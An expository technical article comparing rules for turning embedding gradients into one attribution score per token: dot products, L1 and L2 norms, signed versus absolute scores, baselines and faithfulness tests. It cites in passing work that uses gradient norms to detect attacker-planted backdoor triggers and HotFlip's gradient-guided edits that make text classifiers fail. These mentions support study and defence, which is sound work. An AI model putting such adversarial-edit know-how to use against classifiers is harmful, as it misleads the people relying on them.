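# Turning embedding gradients into one score per token: dot products, norms and signs

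## From hundreds of numbers per token to one

Gradient attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a neural network's output. They use differentiation to compute how fast the output would change if each number in the input changed slightly, and they treat a fast change as a sign of importance. Researchers developed them on images and applied them to text in the mid-2010s. Developers often use them for debugging. For example, film reviews often contain a rating such as "3 out of 10", and a sentiment classifier that has learned to look for the rating can do well on a test set while largely ignoring the rest of the review. A good attribution would show the developer which words the prediction depended on.

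A neural network takes in each word as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so differentiation gives that many values per word. To highlight the important words, researchers need to reduce these values to one score per word. They use several rules to do this, and different rules can highlight different words in the same sentence, even with the same model.

### Tokens and embeddings

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced Google's model of that name, gives a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives one of 201,088. For each token in the vocabulary, the model stores an embedding x, which is a vector, or ordered list, of d numbers. The model starts processing a token by looking up its embedding. Training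 adjusts the numbers in the embeddings along with the model's other parameters.

The length d has grown greatly. *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) used 10 numbers per word, and *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) used 60 in its sentiment models. The smaller BERT has 768 and the larger has 1,024. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists 4,096 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 8,192 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

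A single entry in an embedding rarely means anything a person could name. There is no reason to expect entry 412 of the vector for "hate" to represent negativity. Li and colleagues did see a few dimensions in their models that marked negation, but the information usually lies in the pattern across all d entries. In *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) say they want one score per word because d separate importance scores have no interpretation if the dimensions themselves have none.

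### The target and the gradient

A derivative needs a single output number to be the derivative of. That number is the target, and the person doing the explaining chooses it. A classifier produces a raw score for each class k, the logit s_k, and usually converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))

The target can be the logit or the probability of the predicted class, and Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) ran their methods on both in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. It can also be the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. For classifiers the loss is normally −log p_k, where k is the correct class. Zaman and Belinkov (2022) compare the loss with the score of the top prediction in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*.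 A generative model has one logit for every token it might produce next, so the target can be the logit of one particular next token. It can also be the difference between two logits. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses this difference in one example to explain why a model preferred "has" to "have".

Write y for the target. The gradient g of a token is the vector of partial derivatives of y with respect to that token's embedding:

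g_i = ∂y/∂x_i, for i = 1, …, d

Each entry g_i measures how fast y changes when entry i of the embedding changes and everything else stays fixed. If g_1 = −0.6, then raising x_1 by 0.01 lowers y by about 0.006. This figure is approximate because the network is not linear, and it holds only for small changes.

A model with 768-dimensional embeddings returns 768 gradient values per token. Words are discrete, so the input can't move slightly from "hate" towards "love" in the vocabulary. The embedding is the earliest point at which the input consists of numbers that can vary smoothly, so differentiation stops there and gives one value per embedding dimension. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, computes these values for every token in one backward pass. For a 20-token sentence, BERT-base returns 20 × 768 = 15,360 numbers. A model with 8,192 dimensions would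 return 163,840.

Li and colleagues plotted the whole table as a heatmap. For "I hate the movie", it has a row for each word and a column for each of the 60 dimensions, and the row for "hate" stands out. This works for a short sentence and a small model. For a model with 1,000 dimensions per word, they averaged each word's values into one number.

The choice of target can change the ranking of the tokens, but it doesn't always. Suppose the probability p comes from a single logit s through the sigmoid function, as is usual with two classes. The gradient of the probability is then p(1−p) times the gradient of the logit. This factor is positive and the same for every token in the input, so probability and logit rank the tokens in the same order whichever reduction is used. With a softmax over several classes, the gradient of p_k is p_k times the difference between the gradient of s_k and the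 probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. Because this average includes the other classes, p_k and s_k can rank the tokens differently. The gradient of the loss −log p_k is the gradient of p_k multiplied by −1/p_k. Switching from p_k to the loss therefore keeps the order of the norms but flips the signs of the dot products, so a word that supports the correct class gets a negative dot product. Papers are not always consistent about the target. Li and colleagues define theirs as the class score, then describe their heatmaps as derivatives of the loss.

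### Formulas for the reductions

A reduction is a rule that turns the d numbers for one token into a single score. Some reductions use g alone, while others start from the elementwise product g⊙x, whose entries are g_1x_1, g_2x_2, ..., g_dx_d.

- Dot-product score: g·x = g_1x_1 + … + g_dx_d. It can be positive or negative. To a first approximation it is the amount by which the target would fall if the embedding shrank to zero.
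- Absolute dot product: |g·x|, the same number without its sign.
- Signed mean: (g_1 + … + g_d)/d on the gradient, or (g_1x_1 + … + g_dx_d)/d on the product.
- Absolute mean: (|g_1| + … + |g_d|)/d on the gradient, with a matching version for the product.
- L1 norm of the gradient: ‖g‖₁ = |g_1| + … + |g_d|, a measure of how sensitive the target is to the token.
- L2 norm of the gradient: ‖g‖₂ = √(g_1² + … + g_d²), the ordinary geometric length of g and another measure of sensitivity.
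- Product norm: ‖g⊙x‖₂ = √((g_1x_1)² + … + (g_dx_d)²), which weights each derivative by the size of the embedding entry but does not let positive and negative entries offset each other.

All of these are in use, and the field has not converged on one. Li and colleagues take absolute values. Poerner and colleagues compare the L2 norm with the dot product, and Sushil and colleagues compare those two with the plain sum of the gradient. Sushil and colleagues leave the square root out of their L2 formula, which does not change the order of the tokens. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, apply a mean and an L2 norm to both the gradient and its product with the input. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) uses the L2 norm of the gradient of the predicted logit to look for trigger words planted by an attacker. *GBC* (2026),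 which scores the links between agents in a multi-agent system, offers both the L1 norm and the product with the input.

Later papers often cite Denil and colleagues for the dot product of gradient and embedding. Their formula does compute this dot product, but the saliency they rank by is its absolute value, so citing them for a signed score leaves out part of their method.

In Zaman and Belinkov's comparison, two rows of the same table are labeled "mean" but contain different calculations. For gradient times input, the mean is signed, so positive and negative entries offset each other. For the method they call Saliency, the mean is absolute because the software takes absolute values before averaging. They remark that this makes it analogous to an L1 norm.

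Dividing by the embedding dimension d doesn't change the order or sign of the scores, because d is positive and the same for every token in a model. The signed mean of g⊙x therefore ranks tokens exactly as the dot product does, and the absolute mean of g ranks them exactly as the L1 norm does. Any test that depends only on the order or sign of the scores must give the same result for a mean and its corresponding sum. When Atanasova and colleagues or Zaman and Belinkov report a figure for the mean of gradient times input, a reader can take it as a figure for the dot product. Division does change the size of the scores. A dot product of 0.8 becomes a mean of about 0.001 in a 768-dimensional model, which matters only when comparing raw values across models of different widths.

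Scores that contain x also depend on whether x includes the token's position vector. Models such as GPT-2 add this vector to each token embedding to encode the token's position in the text, as *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes. Adding a fixed vector doesn't change the derivative, so g is the same whether the software differentiates with respect to the token's own vector or the sum. But x is a different vector in the two cases, so two programs can compute the same gradient norms and still get different values of g·x.

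### Three tokens, four dimensions

Take a model with d = 4 and an input of three tokens.

- Token A has x = (1, −1, 2, 0) and g = (0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.9).
- Token B has x = (1, 1, 0, 1) and g = (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2).
- Token C has x = (2, 0, 1, 1) and g = (−0.6, 0, 0.1, 0).

Multiplying entry by entry gives g⊙x = (0.5, −0.5, 0.2, 0) for A, (0.3, 0.3, 0, 0.2) for B and (−1.2, 0, 0.1, 0) for C.

| Score | A | B | C | Order, highest first |
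|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product g·x | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.1 | B, A, C |
| Signed mean of g⊙x | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.275 | B, A, C |
| Absolute dot product | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | C, B, A |
| L1 norm of g | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | A, B, C |
| L2 norm of g | 1.15 | 0.51 | 0.61 | A, C, B |
| Product norm | 0.73 | 0.47 | 1.20 | C, A, B |

Three tokens can be ranked in six possible orders. The dot product, the absolute dot product, the L1 norm, the L2 norm and the product norm each give a different one. The signed mean gives the same order as the dot product, since it is the dot product divided by four.

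The scores disagree because they treat zero embedding entries and minus signs differently. Token A has the largest gradient, and its biggest entry, 0.9, is in the fourth dimension, where the embedding is zero. That entry dominates both gradient norms but drops out of every score that multiplies by x. The remaining products are mostly 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel in the dot product and leave 0.2. They do not cancel in the product norm, because squaring removes the minus sign.

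Token B's products are small, but none is negative, so nothing cancels and they add up to the highest dot product of the three. Token C's dot product comes almost entirely from one entry, −0.6 × 2 = −1.2, which puts C last, as the token that most opposes the target. If the sign is dropped, C ranks first.

B and C also swap ranks between the L1 and L2 norms. B has the larger L1 norm, 1.0 against 0.7, but its gradient is spread over four entries, while C's is almost all in one. Squaring gives large entries more weight, so C has the larger L2 norm. C's largest entry alone contributes 0.36 (0.6 squared) to the sum of squares, more than the 0.26 from all four of B's entries.

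These vectors were made up to separate the rules, so they don't show how often the rules disagree on real text. But the rules do disagree there. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a movie-review sentence in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score of all under the L2 norm of the gradient and the lowest under the dot product. Both scores come from the same BERT sentiment classifier. A developer who suspected that the model linked certain names to good reviews would find support in one set of scores but not the other.

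### How researchers test a score

Judging one reduction better than another requires a standard, and agreement with human intuition is a poor one. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label, distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find agreeable, from faithful ones, which identify what the model relied on. Poerner and colleagues give a good example of the difference. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in a well-known collection of newsgroup posts, and 11 of those are in the electronics group. A classifier trained on the collection probably learns to associate the name with electronics. One explanation method marked the name as relevant in a post, but the human annotator did not. Given the counts, the method was probably right about the classifier.

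Most tests of faithfulness remove words and check how the output changes. DeYoung and colleagues define two such measures. Let r be the set of top-ranked tokens and p the model's probability for the class it originally predicted.

comprehensiveness = p(whole input) − p(input without r)

sufficiency = p(whole input) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words the model used should lower its confidence. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because those words alone should be nearly enough for the same prediction. If a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for a full review, 0.35 without the top words and 0.80 on the top words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.10. To set the size of r, DeYoung and colleagues either use the average length of the human-marked evidence in the dataset or average the results over the top 1, 5,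 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens. Atanasova and colleagues use a similar test, in which they mask 0, 10, 20 percent of the tokens and so on up to all of them, in order of decreasing score, and measure how far the classifier's performance falls.

Ranking by signed or absolute score can change which token is removed first. In the example above, the signed dot product would remove token B first, while the absolute dot product would remove C. If the linear estimate is roughly right, removing C would raise the target, which counts against the score in a comprehensiveness test even though C has the largest effect.

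A known weakness of removal tests is that a review with words removed is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange. The tests can also contradict one another. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports a finding that the explanations needing the fewest removals to flip a model's decision may be the worst on sufficiency. Zaman and Belinkov avoid removal. They give a multilingual model a sentence and its translation, match up the words, and measure how well the two sets of scores correlate, on the principle that a faithful method should treat equivalent inputs alike.

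Another approach is to plant the deciding words, so that they are known in advance. Bastings and colleagues insert artificial tokens into part of a training set so that the tokens determine the label, and train a model on the mixture. They check that it gets nearly every planted example right, while a model without that training does no better than chance. They measure the share of planted tokens that appear in the top k places (precision at k, where k is the number of planted tokens) and how far down the ranking one must go to find them all (mean rank). Sushil and colleagues do something similar with clinical documents whose labels they assign by an explicit rule.

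The planted-word and masking measures don't directly test whether a negative score means what it appears to mean. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, treat this as a separate requirement. The size of a score should match the token's importance, and its sign should match the token's polarity, meaning whether it supports or suppresses the prediction. Their test removes the token whose score w has the largest absolute value and computes ΔC, the model's confidence before the removal minus its confidence after. If w × ΔC is negative, the sign was wrong and the case counts as a violation. They average over three ways of removing a token (deleting it, setting the attention weights on it to zero, and replacing it with a mask token) so that no single one decides the result. A gradient norm is never negative, so under this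 formula it counts as a violation whenever removing its top-scoring token makes the model more confident.

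## The case for the signed dot product

Some researchers favor the dot-product score g·x mainly because it estimates how far the target would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero. A gradient norm is a rate of change, so a reader can't treat it as an amount of the target.

### An estimate of removing the token

Hold every other token fixed and write f(x) for the target as a function of one token's embedding. Close to x, the function is nearly linear and the gradient gives its slope in each dimension. For another vector x′,

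f(x′) ≈ f(x) + g·(x′ − x)

This is the first-order Taylor approximation. Setting x′ to the zero vector and rearranging gives

f(x) − f(0) ≈ g·x

The sum over dimensions comes from the approximation. Shrinking an embedding to zero changes all d entries at once. Entry i accounts for about g_i x_i of the change in the target, and the total is the sum of these signed terms.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, gave this interpretation of gradient times input for image classifiers. They found that multiplying the gradient by the image made the heatmaps much better, and they summed the scores for each pixel's red, green and blue values to get one score per pixel. Summing over embedding dimensions likewise gives one score per token.

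Multiplying the gradient by the input changes what the scores measure, as well as sharpening pictures, according to Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They consider a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But someone who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second will have $115,000, of which $105,000 will come from the first. Multiplying each derivative by the amount invested therefore reverses the ranking. Ancona and colleagues call the derivatives a local attribution and the products a global one, and they think people who want an explanation usually want the global kind. On this view, a gradient norm indicates which token's embedding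 would be most worth changing, while the dot product estimates what each token contributed.

Researchers have tested gradient times input and related methods by setting random groups of input features to zero and comparing the change in the output with the sum of the group's scores. For a shallow sentiment classifier on film reviews, the two correlated almost perfectly at nearly every group size, because the network was close to linear and each word contributed independently of its context. They also proved that none of these methods can match the output change for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly. On Inception V3, a much deeper image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting signs.

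### The derivative for a word in the vocabulary

The same score appears if the words themselves are the input. Represent a token by a one-hot vector h, which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with 1 at the token's own index j and 0 everywhere else. Looking up an embedding is then a matrix multiplication, x = Eh, where column k of E is the embedding e_k of vocabulary token k. The chain rule gives

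∂y/∂h_k = g·e_k

For the token that is present, e_j = x, so the derivative with respect to its one-hot entry is g·x. Multiplying the gradient by the one-hot input sets every other entry to zero. This leaves one number per token, so no further reduction is needed. The d values in g are intermediate results of backpropagation, like those at any hidden layer.

Denil and colleagues derived the score for text in this way. Training their network required gradients only at the embeddings, but they wanted a derivative with respect to the words, so they continued backpropagation through the embedding matrix. A few months earlier, *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (Denil, Demiraj and colleagues, 2014) had scored whole sentences by the dot product of a gradient and a sentence embedding, without the one-hot argument. The later paper extends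 the argument to sentences by imagining a dictionary with a column for every possible sentence.

Their target was the loss against the label the model did not predict. That loss rises as the evidence for the prediction gets stronger, so with two classes a positive dot product marks a word that supports the prediction. Ranking words by absolute value discards this information.

To test the scores, they extracted the top-ranked sentences from film reviews and gave them to a separate Naive Bayes classifier. It was 83.04 percent accurate on full reviews, 82.84 percent on extracts of up to a fifth of the sentences, and 73.20 percent on randomly chosen extracts of the same size. The dot product therefore found relevant sentences, but the experiment did not compare it with a gradient norm.

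Shrikumar and colleagues worked with DNA, where the vocabulary has four letters and the network takes one-hot vectors directly. Gradient times input is then the gradient for the letter that is present, so researchers using this form of input don't have to choose between a sum and a norm.

The one-hot derivatives also estimate what would happen if a different word took the token's place. Replacing token a with token b changes h_a from 1 to 0 and h_b from 0 to 1. To first order the target changes by

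∂y/∂h_b − ∂y/∂h_a = g·e_b − g·e_a = g·(x′ − x)

where x is the old embedding and x′ the new one. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use this difference to find small edits that make a text classifier fail. Their target is the loss, and they look for the swap with the largest estimated increase. One forward and one backward pass give estimates for every possible swap, whereas computing the exact losses would mean running the model on each altered text. Most of their swaps are of single characters, and they adapt the method to words by using one-hot word vectors.

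In the three-token example, token C has x = (2, 0, 1, 1) and g = (−0.6, 0, 0.1, 0). Replacing C with B's word, whose embedding is (1, 1, 0, 1), would change the target by an estimated −0.6 − (−1.1) = 0.5. Shrinking C's embedding to zero would raise the target by an estimated 1.1. Both estimates use the same gradient and differ only in the embedding that replaces C's.

### Scores that add up

The dot product is in the same units as the target, so scores for different tokens can be added. This is most useful in integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). The method compares the input with a baseline representing the absence of information, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them.

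Write F for the target as a function of all the embeddings together, X for the actual input and B for the baseline, with x_t and b_t as the embeddings of token t in each. At a fraction α of the way from B to X, the chain rule gives

dF/dα = Σ_t g_t(α)·(x_t − b_t)

Integrating from α = 0 to α = 1 gives

F(X) − F(B) = Σ_t ḡ_t·(x_t − b_t)

where ḡ_t is the average gradient for token t along the line. Each term on the right is the score of one token, so the scores add up to the difference between the target at the input and the target at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. Bastings and colleagues use exactly this dot product to get a score per token.

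Taking a norm over the dimensions breaks completeness. Suppose two tokens have per-dimension values (0.5, −0.3) and (0.4, −0.1), and the target differs from the baseline by 0.5. The sums over dimensions are 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.5. The L1 norms are 0.8 and 0.5, which add up to 1.3, and the L2 norms are about 0.58 and 0.41, which add up to about 1.0. The total of the L1 norms is never less than the size of the true difference, while the total of the L2 norms can be more or less.

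With completeness, a reader can also add up the scores of any group of inputs. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active, Sundararajan and colleagues found that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46 percent of the score and all other pairs −3 percent. For text, a reader can add the scores of a word's tokens to get a score for the whole word.

Some researchers justify a score by the Taylor approximation but then take a norm. In *GRAIL*, Pala, Toh and Poria (2026) train language models on math problems and give more weight to the reasoning tokens that most affect the final answer. They describe the elementwise product of gradient and embedding as a first-order Taylor-style approximation, and they score each token by the L2 norm of that product. The Taylor estimate is the sum of the product's entries, so the norm does not estimate the effect of removing the token. The norm does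 suit their purpose, because they take the logarithm of the score, which must be positive.

In networks built from ReLUs and max-pooling, gradient times input adds up exactly to the output without any averaging, provided the bias constants count as inputs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and max-pooling keeps the largest of several values. For any particular input each ReLU is on or off and each maximum is fixed, so the network computes a linear function there. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) treats the biases as extra inputs equal to 1. Gradient times input then gives the same scores as layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the units in proportion to their contributions. Shrikumar and colleagues proved a similar result. Transformers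 multiply activations together in attention and rescale them in layer normalization, so the exact result does not carry over to them.

The decomposition can mislead even when it is exact. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a good classifier must cancel out noise. Suppose the first input is signal plus noise, the second is the same noise alone, and the classifier subtracts the second from the first. With a signal of 1 and noise of 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, the output is 1, and the scores are 4 and −3. The second input's score correctly describes its part in the calculation, but it is large even though that input carries no information about the signal. When Kindermans and colleagues added noise to images of handwritten digits, the heatmaps from this rule got worse.

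### Changing the axes

The most mathematical argument for the dot product concerns the axes of the embedding space. Take a trained model and multiply every embedding by an invertible d × d matrix A, then insert a new first layer that multiplies by A⁻¹. The new model gives the same output as the old one for every text. Its embeddings are z = Ax, and by the chain rule its gradients are (A⁻¹)ᵀg. The dot product is the same as before:

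((A⁻¹)ᵀg)·(Ax) = gᵀA⁻¹Ax = gᵀx = g·x

The dot product of a token's embedding and its gradient stays the same if we multiply the embeddings by any invertible matrix A and adjust the rest of the model to compensate. The gradient g becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀg, so its squared L2 norm becomes gᵀA⁻¹(A⁻¹)ᵀg. This equals gᵀg for every g only if AᵀA is the identity matrix, which means A is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Even fewer matrices preserve the L1 norm. The gradients whose L1 norm is at most 1 form a shape with corners at plus and minus one on each axis. A linear map that preserves the norm must send corners to corners, so it can only reorder the axes or flip their signs.

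In the three-token example, multiplying the first embedding dimension by 10 for every token divides the first entry of every gradient by 10. The L2 norms of A, B and C change from 1.15, 0.51 and 0.61 to 1.04, 0.41 and 0.12, so B now ranks above C. The dot products stay at 0.2, 0.8 and −1.1.

The product norm ‖g⊙x‖₂ is unaffected by that rescaling, because each product g_i x_i stays the same, but it changes under rotation. Rotating the first two axes by 45 degrees changes token A's embedding to (1.41, 0, 2, 0) and its gradient to (0, 0.71, 0.1, 0.9). The entries 0.5 and −0.5 in g⊙x become zeros, so the product norm falls from 0.73 to 0.2, while the dot product stays at 0.2. Whether positive and negative dimensions cancel within a token therefore depends partly on the choice of axes, which matters for the question of cancellation in transformers.

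If a score is built from g and x alone and doesn't depend on the choice of axes, then for nonzero vectors it must be a function of g·x. This is because when two pairs of nonzero vectors have the same dot product, some invertible change of axes turns one pair into the other, so both pairs must get the same score. But |g·x| is also a function of g·x, so the argument supports the dot product without settling whether to keep the sign.

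How much this matters depends on whether a trained model's axes are arbitrary. If individual dimensions carry meaning, as Li and colleagues thought a few of their dimensions did for negation, a score that depends on the axes may pick up something real. But someone using a norm should have a reason to trust the axes that training produced.

### Why zero?

One objection to estimating f(x) − f(0) is that the zero vector is not the embedding of any word. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that an all-zero embedding is not a valid input to a text model, unlike a black image, which is a valid input to an image classifier and has an intuitive meaning. They use the zero vector anyway because, they say, training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so embeddings approach zero as words become less important, but they give no measurements to support this.

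The choice of zero also matters when the whole embedding space shifts. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for values from −1 to 0 by adjusting only the bias constants of the first layer. Both networks had the same weights, gradients and outputs, and 98.3 percent accuracy, but gradient times input gave them different heatmaps. By choosing a different shift, they made a pattern of checkered boxes appear in the heatmap of a digit.

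A similar shift is possible in a text model. We can add a fixed vector m to every embedding in the vocabulary and subtract it again in the first layer. The model's output stays the same for every text, but each token's score becomes g·x + g·m, and g·m differs from token to token because g does. With m = (0, 0, 0, 1) in the three-token example, the dot products become 1.1, 1.0 and −1.1, so A now scores higher than B. The gradient norms don't change, which is an advantage of using them.

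Shrikumar and colleagues noticed a version of this problem in one-hot inputs. Exactly one entry is 1 at each position, so adding a constant to all the weights for that position and subtracting it from the bias leaves the output unchanged but changes every derivative there. They recommend subtracting the average weight first.

For embeddings, the equivalent is g·(x − x̄), where x̄ is the vocabulary's average embedding. This score equals the average of −g·(x′ − x) over all words x′ in the vocabulary, which is the estimated average fall in the target when a random vocabulary word replaces the token. Shifting every embedding by the same vector doesn't change the score, because x and x̄ move together, and neither does a change of axes. Bastings and colleagues list the average embedding among the baselines for text, along with the zero vector and the embeddings of special tokens for unknown or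 masked words.

| Score | Rescaling single axes | Rotating the axes | Shifting all embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| g·x | same | same | changes |
| g·(x − x̄) | same | same | same |
| L2 norm of g | changes | same | same |
| L1 norm of g | changes | changes | same |
| Product norm | same | changes | changes |

The objection to a zero baseline is therefore a good reason to choose the baseline carefully, but not to replace the dot product with a norm. HotFlip's estimate avoids this problem because it compares two real words.

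### Where the function bends

The Taylor approximation is accurate for small changes, and shrinking an embedding to zero is a large one. The next term in the expansion shows the size of the problem:

f(x) − f(0) = g·x − ½xᵀHx + …

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The correction grows with the square of the embedding's length, so the estimate can be good for a short embedding and poor for a long one.

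Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple example in which the dot product fails completely, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the dot product is zero too, even though the input accounts for the whole difference f(2) − f(0) = 1.

This also happens in trained networks. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognize DNA sequences that contain both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the example they plot, gradient times input misses GATA, while their method, DeepLIFT, gives both patterns high scores. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, so a unit can get credit even where its gradient is zero.

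Integrated gradients also handles the flat function. Between 0 and 2 the slope is 1 for half the distance and 0 for the rest, so the average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input of 2 gives the correct difference of 1. The method takes more computation, however. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations were usually enough to get within 5 percent, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Because of completeness, a developer can check whether the number is high enough by comparing the sum of the scores with the actual difference in the target.

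Both methods replace the gradient at x with something better and still sum over the dimensions. A norm of the original gradient would not help, because the gradient at x = 2 is zero and so is every norm of it.

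## The case for gradient norms and other unsigned scores

A gradient norm measures how sensitive the target is to small changes in a token's embedding. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a loan classifier depends on applicants' surnames. The surname on one application might add almost nothing to the classifier's score, while a slightly different surname would change the score a lot. The dot product for that token could be close to zero while the gradient norm is large, so the norm is more useful here. It also needs no baseline, such as the zero vector, because it doesn't compare the embedding with anything.

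### From pixels to words

Papers that score words by the size of a gradient usually cite Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), who ranked the pixels of an image this way in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They started from a linear classifier, whose score for a class is w·I + b, where I is the image, w a vector of weights and b a constant. They argued that the size of each weight shows how important the corresponding pixel is. For a deep network, they used the first-order Taylor approximation, whose weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels.

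Ancona and colleagues' investment example is an objection to this argument, since the investment with the larger weight contributed less to the total. But the objection doesn't apply to Simonyan and colleagues' other interpretation, that a large derivative marks a pixel where a small change has a large effect on the score. They expected such pixels to lie on the object in the picture.

A color image gives three derivatives per pixel, and Simonyan et al. kept the largest absolute value of the three. They tested the resulting maps by using them to draw boxes around objects in photographs. The network had learned only from image labels, with no data on where the objects were. In a 2013 competition this method had an error rate of 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner, which did train on locations. Large derivatives therefore tended to fall on or near the object. This is stronger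 evidence that the maps are plausible than that they are faithful, since a network can rely on the background.

Li and colleagues applied the same approximation to text. One of their networks read a sentence and then reproduced it, and they scored each word by its mean absolute derivative. When the network was about to produce "hate", the input words around "hate" scored highest. The input had less influence later in the sentence. When the network was about to produce "boring", the words it had just produced, "plot" and "is", had more influence than the matching part of the input.

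Li and colleagues also found a case in which sensitivity was a poor guide to what the model relied on. When a simple recurrent network was given "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", all the high scores were in the second clause. Yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, and it confidently classified the second clause alone as positive, so it must have relied on the first clause. They suggest that first derivatives are too rough for strongly nonlinear cases. A dot product would probably have missed the first clause too, because tiny derivatives generally give a tiny dot product.

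Later writers applied the pixel argument to whole words. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) describes the salient words as those that need the least change to move the class score the most. Its formula puts a single pair of bars around a vector of derivatives, without specifying which norm is intended. Poerner and colleagues used the L2 norm that same year.

### What each norm measures

Let δ be a small change to one token's embedding. To first order, the target changes by

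g·δ = g_1δ_1 + … + g_dδ_d

The change in the target depends on the direction of δ, but a sensitivity score has to be computed without knowing that direction. Each norm gives the largest change possible under a particular limit on δ.

Suppose the length of the step is at most ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·δ is never larger than ‖g‖₂ times the length of δ, and the two are equal when δ points the same way as g. So

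max g·δ = ε‖g‖₂ over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

The L2 norm of the gradient with respect to a token's embedding is the largest first-order change in the output that a step of unit length in any direction can produce. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to define a token's influence on the output of a large language model.

Now let every coordinate move by up to ε independently. The best choice is to move each one by the full ε in the direction that raises the target, which adds ε|g_i| for coordinate i. The total is

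max g·δ = ε(|g_1| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁ over all δ with |δ_i| ≤ ε

If the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, the best choice is to put the entire change into the coordinate with the largest absolute derivative. The result is ε times the largest |g_i|, the rule that Simonyan and colleagues used for color.

Token A in the three-token example has g = (0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.9). With ε = 0.01, the target can rise by up to 0.0115 under the limit on length, 0.020 under the limit on each coordinate and 0.009 under the limit on the sum. The limit on each coordinate gives the largest rise because it allows longer steps. In 768 dimensions, moving every coordinate by ε makes a step of length 27.7ε.

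The L2 norm also makes the idea of "least change" exact. To raise the target by c, a token's embedding must move a distance of at least c/‖g‖₂, to first order. For an increase of 0.1, token A needs the smallest change, 0.087, because it has the largest norm. Token C needs 0.164 and token B needs 0.196.

The L2 norm ranks tokens in the same order whether we care about a step in the steepest direction or a typical one. For a step of length ε in a random direction, the root mean square change in the target is ε‖g‖₂/√d, which in 768 dimensions is about 1/28 of the maximum. The factor 1/√d is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The L1 norm has no equivalent property for random directions, which is a reason to prefer L2 when the relevant direction is unknown.

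A large value of either norm shows only that the target changes quickly in some direction. The direction in which the target rises fastest may not lead to any token in the vocabulary, and a real edit to a text is never a tiny step. For a particular replacement word, the HotFlip estimate g·(x′ − x) is more informative, and it has a sign.

### Targets with no sign

Some questions also can't be answered with a signed score. A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and someone may want to know which input tokens affect this distribution as a whole. The usual measure of the difference between two distributions is the KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise.

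Suppose the target is the KL divergence between the model's original output and its output after a change δ to one embedding. This target is at its minimum, zero, when δ = 0. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so every first-order score is zero for every token. As Liu and colleagues show, the leading term is quadratic in δ. Averaged over small random steps, it is proportional to

λ_1‖g⁽¹⁾‖₂² + … + λ_d‖g⁽ᵈ⁾‖₂²

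Here g⁽ⁱ⁾ is the gradient, with respect to the token's embedding, of the component of the model's final internal state along direction i. The weight λ_i measures how much the output distribution changes when the final state moves in that direction. The average effect on the distribution is a weighted sum of squared L2 norms, which gives a reason to summarize a gradient by its norm. Computing every term would take one backward pass per dimension, so "Fisher Scope" keeps only the term with the largest weight, which takes a single pass. The paper recommends it for translation, where several next words may be equally acceptable and the logit of any one of them is an arbitrary target.

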